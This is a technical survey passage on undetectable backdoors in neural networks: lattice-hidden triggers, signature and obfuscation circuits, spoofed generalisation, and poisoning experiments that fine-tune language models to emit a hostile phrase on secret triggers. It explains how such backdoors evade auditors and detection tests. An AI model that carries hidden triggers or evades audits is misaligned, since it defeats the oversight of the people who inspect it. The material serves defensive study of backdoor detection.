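Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. The first layer was a frozen 256 × 784 matrix. The network produced embeddings, lists of numbers meant to be similar for similar images, because a classifier's ten outputs would have required a second compressing layer. They added a penalty during training to keep the later layers close to distance-preserving.

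A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89 per cent accurate, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow the network to learn something useful. To make the trigger larger, Bogdanov and colleagues shifted the images' pixel values towards grey to leave room, then added a scaled-up copy of z. The shift lowered accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its triggered version were much closer than those of two different ankle boots.

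A second experiment tested whether simple algorithms could match a planted vector in a single layer with 100 columns. The first algorithm picks the shortest column of A, which amounts to changing one input by 1. The second, Cool, fixes the entries of the vector one at a time. The third, KernelRound, takes a real vector that A sends to zero and keeps only its signs. Cool and KernelRound each had 100 attempts. The figures below are norms of Az, and they are consistent with giving the entries of A variance 1/n and dividing the norm by the length of z. The "honest minimum" column was calculated separately from the expected number of solutions, and gives the smallest value that a ±1 vector would be likely to reach in an honest matrix.

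| Rows | Planted vector | Honest minimum | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0002 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.009 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vectors beat the best alternative by a factor of 200 to 400 million, but they are far smaller than anything an honest matrix would contain. If they were close to the minimum for an honest matrix, the factors would be only about 130, 10 and 4.

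The LLL algorithm is a more serious threat, because an extremely small κ makes z an unusually short vector in a lattice. Bogdanov and colleagues ran LLL on matrices with up to 50 columns and 10/3 times as many columns as rows. It failed to find z whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10⁻⁵ for 15 rows. They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail beyond 50 columns. This seems too optimistic, since lattice software with extended precision routinely handles hundreds of dimensions, and they did not test stronger methods such as BKZ. The comparison at 100 columns is therefore weak evidence that the key is hard to find.

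They also applied the D'Agostino–Pearson normality test to each row of a backdoored matrix with 30 rows, and every p-value was above 0.1. This test checks only whether a row's entries are skewed or have unusually heavy or light tails. Even a matrix with the all-ones key from the comparison above would pass, although the entries in each of its rows sum to almost exactly zero.

### What the theorem guarantees at these sizes

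For the Fashion-MNIST layer, n/m is only about 3, and ±1 solutions start to exist at a κ of about 0.15. At κ = 0.16, an honest matrix would have about five million of them. Adding such a z to x changes each of the 256 numbers in Ax by at most 4.5, while a random ±1 vector typically changes them by 28. The overall change is about 11 times smaller with the key than with a random vector.

Theorem 7 guarantees nothing here, because its formula is meaningful only above 1 and gives 8.4/448, or about 0.02, before the leaky ReLUs reduce it further. With 256 rows, the formula would exceed 1 only above about 2,500 inputs, even ignoring constants and the leaky ReLUs. The value is low partly because strength is based on absolute distances in the output. Changing one pixel by a single grey level moves Ax by about 16, while adding z moves it by about 41, so anyone can get a smaller output change than the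 key gives by barely changing the image. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an alternative definition that divides by the size of the input change. By that measure the key does about six times better than rounding a vector to its signs, as KernelRound does, but no theorem rules out a better fast algorithm at this ratio of columns to rows.

The statistical guarantee is also loose. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact total variation distance for future work, but the calculations above give a fair estimate. The sum-of-squares test has an advantage of about 0.16, and no test can exceed about 0.23. An auditor with one model would learn little from the test. With a hundred models from the same supplier, each with a fresh first layer, the average sum of squares would be about four standard deviations too low, enough to expose the tampering.

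A supplier can plant a much closer collision but loses the statistical guarantee. With κ a hundred times smaller, at 0.0015, only about one honest 256 × 784 matrix in 10⁵¹² would contain a solution. An auditor with unlimited time could try all 2⁷⁸⁴ possible vectors and treat any success as proof of tampering, so the total variation distance is almost 1. The planted vectors in the table also lack the guarantee. With 10 rows and a κ of about 10⁻⁹, which fits the reported norms, an honest matrix would contain about 10⁻⁶¹ solutions on average.

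Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that such strong backdoors are still computationally undetectable. The sum-of-squares test works however small κ is, so the backdoors can be undetectable only in the weaker sense that every efficient test's advantage goes to zero as m/n does.

### Proving who made a model

The same construction could let a developer prove that a model is theirs. The developer keeps z secret and reveals it if someone disputes the model's origin. A verifier then runs the model on the all-zeros input and on z, and accepts if the outputs are close enough. The verifier doesn't need access to the weights. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes, even with all the weights.

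The developer can use z as proof only once, because anyone who sees it can repeat the proof. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that, instead of revealing z, the developer give a zero-knowledge proof of knowing a suitable one. Such proofs are often slow, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

The proof establishes only the origin of the first layer. Someone else could keep that layer and train new layers on top of it, and z would still pass as long as those layers were bi-Lipschitz. The proof is also easy to remove. In a layer with 10,000 inputs, adding independent random noise of size 0.01 to each weight would change every entry of Az by about 1, making z no better than the collision anyone can get by changing a single input by 1. The noise is only about 1 per cent of a typical weight, so a thief could probably erase the proof with little effect on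 the model's accuracy.

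## Circuits hidden by signatures and by obfuscation

The backdoors described so far hide a direction among random numbers, so they need a network that contains random weights. A supplier can also attach a small circuit to a finished network of any kind. The circuit gives its owner much finer control over the output than a hidden direction does. But it is easier to detect, and proving that nobody can detect it requires obfuscation, one of the most powerful and computationally demanding tools in cryptography.

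### A signature check beside the classifier

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key, used to sign any message, and a public verification key, used to check signatures. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a signature scheme to put a backdoor into any classifier h. They divide each input into a message w, a single bit y and a block σ with room for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

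h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The owner of the signing key sets y to the answer they want and replaces σ with the signature of (w, y). If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The input must be long enough to hold a signature, which is 512 bits in many common schemes. An image can easily hold one, but a loan application with five short fields might be too short.

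If an auditor found an input on which h and h̃ gave different answers, the auditor would have forged a signature, because h̃ by definition differs from h only on inputs that contain a valid signature of their own message. This holds even if the auditor has read every weight of both models, because the weights of h̃ contain the verification key but not the signing key. The backdoor does not affect accuracy for a similar reason. If genuine applications contained valid signatures more than negligibly often, anyone could forge signatures by collecting applications.

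Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version in which a secret checksum replaces the signature. The network computes n parities of the input and compares them with a stored n-bit pattern. An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern matches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Queries would not reveal this backdoor either, but anyone who read the pattern in the weights could trigger it. With a signature scheme, an auditor who reads the weights can check whether an input is a trigger but cannot make one.

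The check is still visible because the network must carry out a public verification procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues run that procedure in parallel with the original network and add a final unit that selects one of the two outputs. An auditor who traced the connections would find a large block of units that receives the input but almost never affects the answer. For some lattice-based signatures, the block needs only four layers, so adding it would not deepen a network that already has four. Goldwasser and colleagues think these versions look more like naturally trained networks, but could not prove it. Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since compiled cryptographic circuits into transformer language models.

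### Non-replicability

A single use of the Fourier-feature backdoor can reveal its key. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, because a customer who buys one altered loan application learns a signature that works only for that application.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers. Both have the model, but one can also request triggered versions of polynomially many inputs. Each attacker must produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, without reusing a triggered input it has received. The backdoor is non-replicable if the requests improve the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

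The proof shows that an attacker without access to triggered inputs can simulate them. The attacker generates a key pair, replaces the model's verification key with the new one, and uses the new signing key to answer each request for a triggered input. A successful attack on this altered model cannot contain a newly forged signature, so it must exploit an ordinary weakness of the classifier. The original model has the same weakness, so the attack works there too.

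The definition is comparative because many classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone can find. Non-replicability ensures only that seeing existing triggers does not help anyone find more adversarial examples. It does not make the easily found ones harder to find.

### A network with zero gradient

Further training can leave a hidden circuit intact. A customer without the signing key will have no valid signatures in the training data, so the signature check fails on every example. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit that is off when the check fails, small changes to the check's weights don't affect the network's output. The gradient, which measures how the loss responds to such changes, is therefore zero for these weights, and gradient descent doesn't change them.

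Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general theorem about networks of threshold units, which always output 0 or 1. Any such network N can be rewritten as a network N′ that gives the same output on every input and has zero gradient for every input and loss function. N′ is one layer deeper and about three times as large.

The construction places three copies of N side by side and takes a majority vote. If the copies output v₁, v₂ and v₃, the final unit returns 1 when

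v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. A small change to the final unit's cutoff or to one of its coefficients doesn't change the output either. As long as the copies agree, the sum is either 0 or 3, so the cutoff could be anywhere between those values. One of the three coefficients could also fall from 1 to almost −1/2 without changing the result. Since no small change to any single weight changes any output, every partial derivative of the output is zero. By the chain rule, so is the gradient of any loss computed from the output.

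The theorem is less of an obstacle to a determined customer than it may seem. A threshold network already has zero gradient except when some unit's sum lies exactly at its cutoff, which is why people who train networks by gradient descent use units with useful slopes instead. The three copies remove only those exceptions. The theorem also doesn't cover penalties on the weights themselves, such as weight decay, whose gradient is not zero. Changing weights in two copies at once can alter the vote, and three identical copies of a network would be obvious to anyone who looked.

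### Indistinguishability obfuscation

To hide the signature check, a supplier would have to scramble the network so thoroughly that nobody could follow how it works. Ideally the scrambled version would reveal nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator of this kind is an efficient randomised algorithm that turns a circuit C into a circuit iO(C) with two properties:

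1. iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
2. If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and agree on every input, then iO(C₀) and iO(C₁) are computationally indistinguishable.

This is easy with unlimited computing time. The obfuscator can go through all circuits of C's size in alphabetical order and return the first one that computes the same function as C, a known method described in *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025). The obfuscator then returns the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of the same size.

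Doing it efficiently is much harder, and cryptanalysts broke several early proposals. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Two concern noisy linear equations, one concerns elliptic-curve groups with a pairing operation, and one concerns very simple pseudorandom generators. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve assumption. Constructions meant to resist quantum computers tend to rely on newer assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) describes a 2025 candidate that depends on Equivocal LWE, a problem introduced with it.

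Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) still takes too much computation to be usable. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), Chris Peikert pointed out that computing on encrypted data had become many orders of magnitude faster in about a decade, and he expected something similar for obfuscation. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) needed iO for their signature scheme but built it without iO. The best post-quantum construction enlarges a circuit by only slightly more than a constant factor, but even that increase was too much for them.

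In a version of *Diamond iO* revised in June 2026, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they have made one step of evaluating an obfuscated program at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time. Even if it took only a nanosecond, one evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a team working on an implementation, lists obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits as a goal for the third quarter of 2026, whereas one Fashion-MNIST image has 6,272 bits.

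### From a network to a circuit and back

Even if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) added no overhead, it would not hide a backdoor directly. Its guarantee applies only to circuits that agree on every input, and a backdoored classifier disagrees with the original on its triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore considered iO too weak, at least if used naively, to make a backdoor undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

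In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues get around this by assuming that even an honest supplier obfuscates. The supplier trains a network by any method, converts it to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back to a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

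A network can be converted into a circuit by truncating each input to k binary digits and carrying out the network's arithmetic with AND, OR and NOT gates. If the network's output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any input, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most L/2ᵏ. For L = 100 and k = 20, the difference is less than 0.0001.

Converting the circuit back into a ReLU network is harder because the network's output changes continuously with its input, while binary digits jump. For example, the first binary digit flips from 0 to 1 as a number passes one half. The network therefore cannot extract digits correctly at every point, so the conversion evaluates the circuit at 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the n-number input and takes the median answer. Each input number can come too close to a jump in at most one copy, so the network extracts the digits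 correctly in at least n + 1 copies. These are a majority, so the median lies within the range of their answers. An image of 784 pixels requires 1,569 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

The theorem for this step assumes that nearby inputs give nearby outputs. A backdoored circuit violates the assumption at its triggers, where changing one low-order digit can switch the backdoor off. The published proof doesn't account for this, but the triggers still work because each number in a trigger has exactly k digits, so all but one of the trigger's shifted copies round down to the trigger itself.

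Converting the obfuscated circuits back into networks doesn't make them easier for an auditor to tell apart. Both suppliers use the same public procedure for the conversion, so a test that could distinguish the final networks could also be used to distinguish the circuits.

### Why a dormant branch looks like a live one

Kalavasis and colleagues guard the backdoor with a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches λ bits to 2λ bits. A supplier might instead try a logical formula that some input satisfies in the dishonest version and none satisfies in the honest version. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is expected to handle every formula, but NP-hardness does not provide a way to generate formulas that are reliably hard.

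They store a 2λ-bit string r in the circuit and reserve part of the input, s, for a possible seed. Let C be the original circuit and Ĉ the behaviour that the attacker wants. The combined circuit is

Cᵣ(x) = Ĉ(x) if G(s) = r and the input contains a valid signature, and C(x) otherwise.

The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable and plays no part in hiding it. The proof of undetectability compares three obfuscated circuits:

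1. The honest circuit is C, padded with idle gates until it is as large as Cᵣ.
2. The dormant circuit is Cᵣ with r chosen at random from all 2²ᵏ strings of length 2k, where k now stands for λ. At most 2^λ of these strings are outputs of G, so with probability at least 1 − 2^(−λ) no seed gives r. The branch can then never run, and Cᵣ agrees with C on every input. By the definition of iO, no efficient test can tell the obfuscated dormant circuit from the obfuscated honest one.
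3. The live circuit is Cᵣ with r = G(s*) for a secret seed s*. If a test could tell it from the dormant circuit, anyone could use the test to break the generator. They would take a string that might be random or pseudorandom, build Cᵣ around it, obfuscate the result and run the test.

A test's advantage in telling the honest circuit from the live one is therefore at most the sum of its advantage against the obfuscator, its advantage against the generator, and 2^(−λ), all of which are small. For λ = 128, the last term is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If λ were only 2, G could reach up to four of the sixteen possible strings, and a branch meant to be dormant would be live up to a quarter of the time.

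The published proof does not mention the padding, but the definition of iO requires it. An honest supplier must therefore pad its circuit to the size of the backdoored one. For a classifier, the padding only has to match the size of a generator, a signature check and a constant answer. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues let Ĉ be a complete second model. If Ĉ is as large as the original and shares no gates with it, the honest supplier has to pad its circuit to about twice its unpadded size. A customer who knew how large the circuit should be and refused to accept padding could notice the difference by counting gates.

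The version for language models also assumes a way to hide a seed in ordinary text without changing its apparent meaning. Kalavasis and colleagues do not construct one, and they leave non-replicability for language models to future work. For classifiers, they state that non-replicability depends on obfuscation because an inspector could otherwise read the secret signing key. This seems to be a mistake, because the circuit contains only the verification key and the 2022 proof of non-replicability works without obfuscation.

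### A simple program padded to a larger size

The same definition also matters for judging complexity from weights. For example, one loan program might always deny, with idle gates added to bring it to some size s. A second, tangled program, also of size s, might search the application for three positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³ and approve only if it finds them. No such numbers exist, by a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the second program always denies too.

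Someone who read the two programs would see which one was simple. After obfuscation and conversion to networks, no efficient test can tell which network came from which program. Compressed size, weight norms, the number of active units and every other efficiently computable function of the weights must have nearly the same distribution for both networks, so none of them can measure how simple the original program was. The padding is necessary because without it the obfuscated version of the short program could be smaller.

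This does not yet show that simplicity stays hidden. Both programs compute the same simple function, and the definition requires only that their obfuscated versions look alike. An obfuscator that always returned the smallest equivalent circuit would satisfy the definition perfectly and reveal that the function was simple. No efficient obfuscator can do this unless P equals NP, since it would have to recognise every circuit that always outputs 0. But the definition alone leaves open how much an efficient obfuscator might reveal.

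The dormant branch closes this gap. Let C be the program that always denies, and let Ĉ contain a table of a million random bits. When an input contains the secret seed and a number i, the live circuit returns the i-th entry of the table. Its function has no description much shorter than a million bits, because anyone with a description and enough time could recover the table from it. The dormant circuit's function is "always deny". The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues allows any Ĉ, so an obfuscated live circuit is indistinguishable from an obfuscated program that always denies, padded to the same size. Therefore, no efficient measure can reliably assign low complexity to one and high complexity to the other.

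The weights of the simple network can also have a short description. If the supplier generates the obfuscator's random choices from a 256-bit seed, the weights can be rebuilt from the instruction "always deny", the size s, the seed, and the programs for padding, obfuscation and conversion. The weights of the complex network have no description much shorter than the table. If iO and one-way functions exist, the simple network's weights and function are both undetectably simple, even to an auditor who reads every weight.

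Anyone can still see the network's size, which gives an upper bound on its complexity. As with the billion generated weights, the supplier can later prove that the network is simple by revealing the seed, in this case along with the short program.

### Models that only appear to generalise

A model can also fit its training data perfectly and fail on everything else. In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) ask whether an auditor can recognise such a model without fresh data. In one of their examples, a company publishes a drug study together with a model that recommends treatments. Doctors can check the model against the study's data, but a new study would be far too expensive.

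Moitra and colleagues say that a training algorithm strongly spoofs a function if the model it returns meets three conditions. The model is always right on the training set. It is equally likely to be right on all valid inputs or on exactly half of them. No efficient auditor, even with the training set and the complete program, can tell which with probability greater than two-thirds. Moitra and colleagues prove that strong spoofing is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists and if there are signature schemes in which each message has only one valid signature.

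In this construction, every valid input consists of a random string, a public verification key, a set of hash functions that map long strings to short ones, and signatures for the string's hash values. Anyone can check that an input is valid, but only the owner of the signing key can create new valid inputs. The correct answer is always 1, so the function is constant on valid inputs. The training algorithm tosses a coin and obfuscates either a program that always returns 1 or a program that returns 1 on the training set but is wrong on half of all valid inputs.

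The proof starts by comparing a program P with P′, which is identical except that it returns a blank for every input containing one particular signature that is not in the training set. Suppose a test could tell the obfuscated versions of P and P′ apart. For each bit position i, an attacker could write a program that reads the signature in its input and returns a blank only if bit i is 0. The attacker does not need to know the signature, because any input that contains it supplies it. This program matches P on every input if bit i is 1 and P′ if bit i is 0, so running the test on its obfuscated version would reveal the bit. Repeating this for every position would reveal the whole signature, which would be a forgery.

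An auditor therefore cannot notice when a program starts to reject one hash value that does not occur in the training set. Moitra and colleagues reject such values one at a time until only those that occur in the training set remain. With 1,000 training examples they use 12-bit hash values, so there are only 4,096 values to consider for each hash function. An input outside the training set passes any one hash function's check with probability at most 1/4. If the random strings have n′ bits, there are n′ hash functions and 2^(n′) possible strings, so the expected number of strings outside the training set that pass every check is at most 2^(n′) · 4^(−n′) = 2^(−n′).

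At the end of this process, the good program and the bad one both return 1 on the training set and a blank on everything else. They now compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable. Since no step along the way was noticeable, the two original programs must also have been indistinguishable. Moitra and colleagues explicitly pad all the programs to the same length and make each one wait until a fixed time step before it answers, because its running time could otherwise reveal which program it is.

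The result limits attempts to predict a network's error on new data from its weights. Some proven bounds on this error use the product of the layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch a vector. A valid bound must be at least 1/2 for every model that is wrong half the time. If it is also efficient to compute, it must be at least 1/2 for at least two thirds of the perfect models too, because otherwise one could use it to distinguish the perfect models from those that are wrong half the time more often than the theorem allows.

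Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result without any cryptographic assumption. For any fixed exponent c, a supplier allowed a larger polynomial running time can spoof every auditor limited to about nᶜ steps, for infinitely many n. The proof depends on the permanent, a matrix quantity similar to the determinant but apparently much harder to compute. If the permanent is easy to compute, the supplier can predict how every short, fast test will behave and construct data that defeats them all. If it is hard, permanents provide bits that a fast auditor cannot predict.

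Both theorems use specially built data. An auditor who could obtain a few dozen fresh examples would notice a model that was wrong half the time. The construction prevents this by putting signatures into the inputs, but ordinary photographs and medical records contain no signatures.

### Whether obfuscated weights are suspicious in themselves

Goldwasser and colleagues object that the models in *Spoofing Generalization* do not look like the output of any natural training algorithm. The same objection applies to the obfuscated pipeline, because a customer who expects an ordinary network can reject an obfuscated one.

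Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest developers have good reasons to obfuscate. Someone who has a model's weights can copy the developer's methods, reuse parts of the model for other tasks, and sometimes extract private training data. Software companies already distribute machine code instead of source code for similar reasons. A developer with a perfect obfuscator could let customers run a model on their own computers and reveal no more than an online service would. (iO does not promise this much, since its guarantee only compares equivalent circuits.)

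Some developers of protective software do scramble weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) studies schemes in which a device's secure hardware disguises a language model's weights, for example by reordering and rescaling them, before an ordinary graphics processor computes with them. The secure hardware then recovers the correct result. One scheme has about the same overhead as an earlier one called ArrowCloak, and takes 27.4 percentage points off the accuracy of the copy that a particular attack can build.

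This supports the claim that honest suppliers may want to deliver scrambled weights, but it does not supply the honest distribution that the theorem needs. Reordering and rescaling a matrix is not guaranteed to make equivalent networks indistinguishable. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether such heuristic methods could hide a backdoor in practice. For now, a customer who refuses every network obfuscated with iO loses nothing, because no honest supplier could feasibly make one.

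The objection is weaker against the argument about simplicity. A complexity measure meant to work on any file of weights must handle obfuscated networks, however odd they look, and under the stated assumptions no efficient measure can. Someone who wants to measure only networks produced by ordinary training can set these examples aside, but then needs a reason to believe that ordinary training does not hide simplicity in some other way.

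## Which hidden structures training can produce by itself

In every construction so far, someone plants the hidden structure by choosing random numbers, editing weights or attaching a circuit. Ordinary training instead starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit labelled examples. Whether it can produce cryptographically hidden structure depends on whether that structure is in the rule the network learns or in the weights that implement it.

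### Installing a rule means learning it

An attacker who cannot edit the weights may still be able to poison the training data, for instance by adding examples that pair a trigger with a harmful answer. Choudhary and colleagues note that no poisoning attack is guaranteed to evade every efficient detector. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned labels cannot install a trigger rule that is hard to learn.

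Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution D, labels them using V and trains a model on them. V may influence training only through the choice of D and these labels, so the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers must not depend on it. The backdoor must also be judged on D. Installation succeeds if the backdoor fires on nearly all triggers from D and on few other inputs.

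The lemma is that any efficient procedure that succeeds is also an efficient learning algorithm for V. The proof is short:

1. Take a labelled sample and run the attacker's training procedure on it.
2. To classify a new input x, run the resulting model on x and check whether the backdoor fires.
3. Both steps are efficient and use nothing about V except the labelled sample. If the model misses at most 5 per cent of triggers and fires on at most 5 per cent of other inputs, this classifier disagrees with V on at most 5 per cent of inputs from D.

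An efficient poisoning procedure can install V only if V is efficiently learnable from examples. In that case, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn V too, if necessary by rerunning the attacker's procedure. Basing V on a secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is in the prompt, and otherwise the key reaches the weights only through the labels.

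No efficient training procedure can therefore learn pseudorandom functions from labels on random inputs, even though shallow networks can compute them. Five layers of majority gates are enough if factoring certain products of two primes is hard, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts. Someone who knows the key can write down the weights of such a circuit.

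### Four language models

Kaneko tested the lemma on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Both trigger rules multiply the 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results, take the remainder after dividing by 1,024, and fire if that remainder is at least 512. In the easy rule, one secret weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule only checks whether the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them is an instance of Learning With Rounding, a relative of Learning With Errors in which rounding replaces the random noise.

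The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with a fixed hostile phrase. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on as many labelled examples to detect whether an input was a trigger. The table gives percentages after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker on training data |
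|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 | 87 |

With ten triggers, both sides performed close to chance on the easy rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, neither improved at any sample size.

Attacker and defender ran nearly the same training, so their agreement adds only weak evidence for the lemma. The failure on the hard rule is more informative. But 16 secret weights are far fewer than cryptographers use, so the experiment shows only that one standard fine-tuning recipe failed, and other efficient learners might succeed. The models also memorised much of the training data for the hard rule. Their 82 per cent accuracy on that data means that the backdoor fired on at least 64 per cent of the training triggers.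 An attacker who kept those examples would have thousands of working triggers, even though the models had not learned the rule.

Kaneko also tried three published poisoning attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent respectively, and the defender's was 84, 80 and 88. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but a defender with enough labelled examples can learn their trigger rules about as well as the attacker can install them.

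### What the lemma leaves out

The lemma does not apply if the attacker can tamper with the random numbers used in training, edit the weights directly, have the model call an outside service, or train on inputs optimised against the key. The Fourier-feature backdoor tampers with the random numbers, and the signature backdoor edits the weights.

The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers. Suppose the rule is that the input contains one particular random string of 20 letters. A poisoner can install this rule easily because every poisoned trigger contains the string. A defender with a few of those examples would spot the string at once, but a defender without any would have to search about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings by querying the model.

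A defender with access to the weights can sometimes use them to get the missing examples. Kaneko tested rules that fire only if an input contains all of k chosen strings. An existing tool, Piccolo, searched the backdoored model's weights for likely triggers, and the defender labelled the candidates by running the model. For k up to 2, this worked as well as having the true labels. For k from 3 to 8, it typically took about three times as many examples. At k = 10, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy with 10,000 examples.

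### Why gradients reveal so little about a parity

Gradient descent fails to learn Kaneko's hard rule for much the same reason that it fails to learn a simpler function called a parity. A parity returns +1 if an even number of bits in a secret subset of the input are 1, and −1 otherwise. An input of d bits has 2ᵈ possible subsets.

Parities are easy to learn by algebra, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2. Suppose the secret subset contains an odd number of the 1s in 110, an even number of those in 011 and an odd number of those in 001. The third example shows that the third bit is in the subset. The second example then shows that the second bit is too, and the first shows that the first bit is not. For d-bit inputs, slightly more than d random examples are usually enough.

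Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to learn random parities. The networks were large enough to represent any parity, but at around 30 input bits they made no progress beyond guessing in a reasonable time. A short calculation explains why. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the secret parity. If the loss is ½(p(x) − h(x))², its gradient with respect to the weights is

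E[p(x)∇p(x)] − E[h(x)∇p(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the secret. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared lengths of this term, added up over all 2ᵈ parities, come to at most G² = E[‖∇p(x)‖²]. For a random parity, the expected squared length is therefore at most

G²/2ᵈ.

At d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret typically has length G/32,768 or less. Averaging over a batch of b examples gives a random error of order G/√b, so the batch would need about a billion examples to make the error as small as that part of the gradient. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so a larger network does not help unless it also has much larger gradients.

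The same argument applies to every statistical-query algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if each query averages values between −1 and 1 and the answer may be off by up to τ, one query can test for only about 1/τ² parities. With d = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query tests for about a million of the roughly 10³⁰ parities, so an algorithm would need about 10²⁴ queries to cover them all.

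This shows that every such algorithm fails on some parities, but not that it fails on a particular one, such as the parity of all the input bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that training does fail on particular parities for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and some random noise in each training step. The gradients are so small that training amounts to a random walk. But the theorem's constants are loose. For a network just wide enough to represent the parity, a million steps, and starting weights and noise with standard deviation 1, the theorem applies only to parities of more than about 2,200 bits.

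Even a function with no secret can be hard for an ordinary network to learn. One example is the function that adds up d inputs, each +1 or −1, and returns the remainder on division by 8. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) proves that fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights cannot efficiently learn this function from noisy examples by stochastic gradient descent, assuming that learning parities from noisy labels is hard. Gaussian weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so flipping the signs of some inputs does not affect how well training works. A network that could learn the original function could therefore also learn it with a secret set of signs flipped, which would solve the noisy parity problem.

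### Easier inputs and weaker generators

How hard a rule is to learn also depends on the inputs. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) applies a similar gradient calculation to Learning With Errors. At a typical cryptographic size, with 544 secret numbers and a modulus of about 1,000, the bound on the gradient's variance contains a factor of about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ if the inputs are uniformly random, and a much larger one if they come from a narrower range. Takhanov cites an earlier attack on problems with 50 secret numbers, most of them 0 and the rest 1. A neural network recovered the whole secret when the inputs covered the lowest 40 per cent of the range, but only about 80 per cent of the secret when they covered 65 per cent of the range.

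Data that looks random is not necessarily hard to learn either. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers to predict permuted congruential generators, which include the default generator in the numerical library NumPy. At each step, these generators multiply a hidden number, add a constant and keep the remainder after dividing by a modulus. They scramble the hidden number's bits to produce the output. The transformers could predict sequences whose multipliers and constants they had never seen. An earlier paper, *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), found that transformers could learn generators without the scrambling step, with moduli up to 2³².

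For the main scrambled generator, the model needed about ½√m outputs to predict the next one with 90 per cent accuracy, or about 1,000 outputs at m = 2²², the largest size tested. NumPy's default generator has m = 2¹²⁸, so the model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs if the trend continued. The results do not threaten cryptographically secure generators, because the generators tested were never meant to be secure in that sense.

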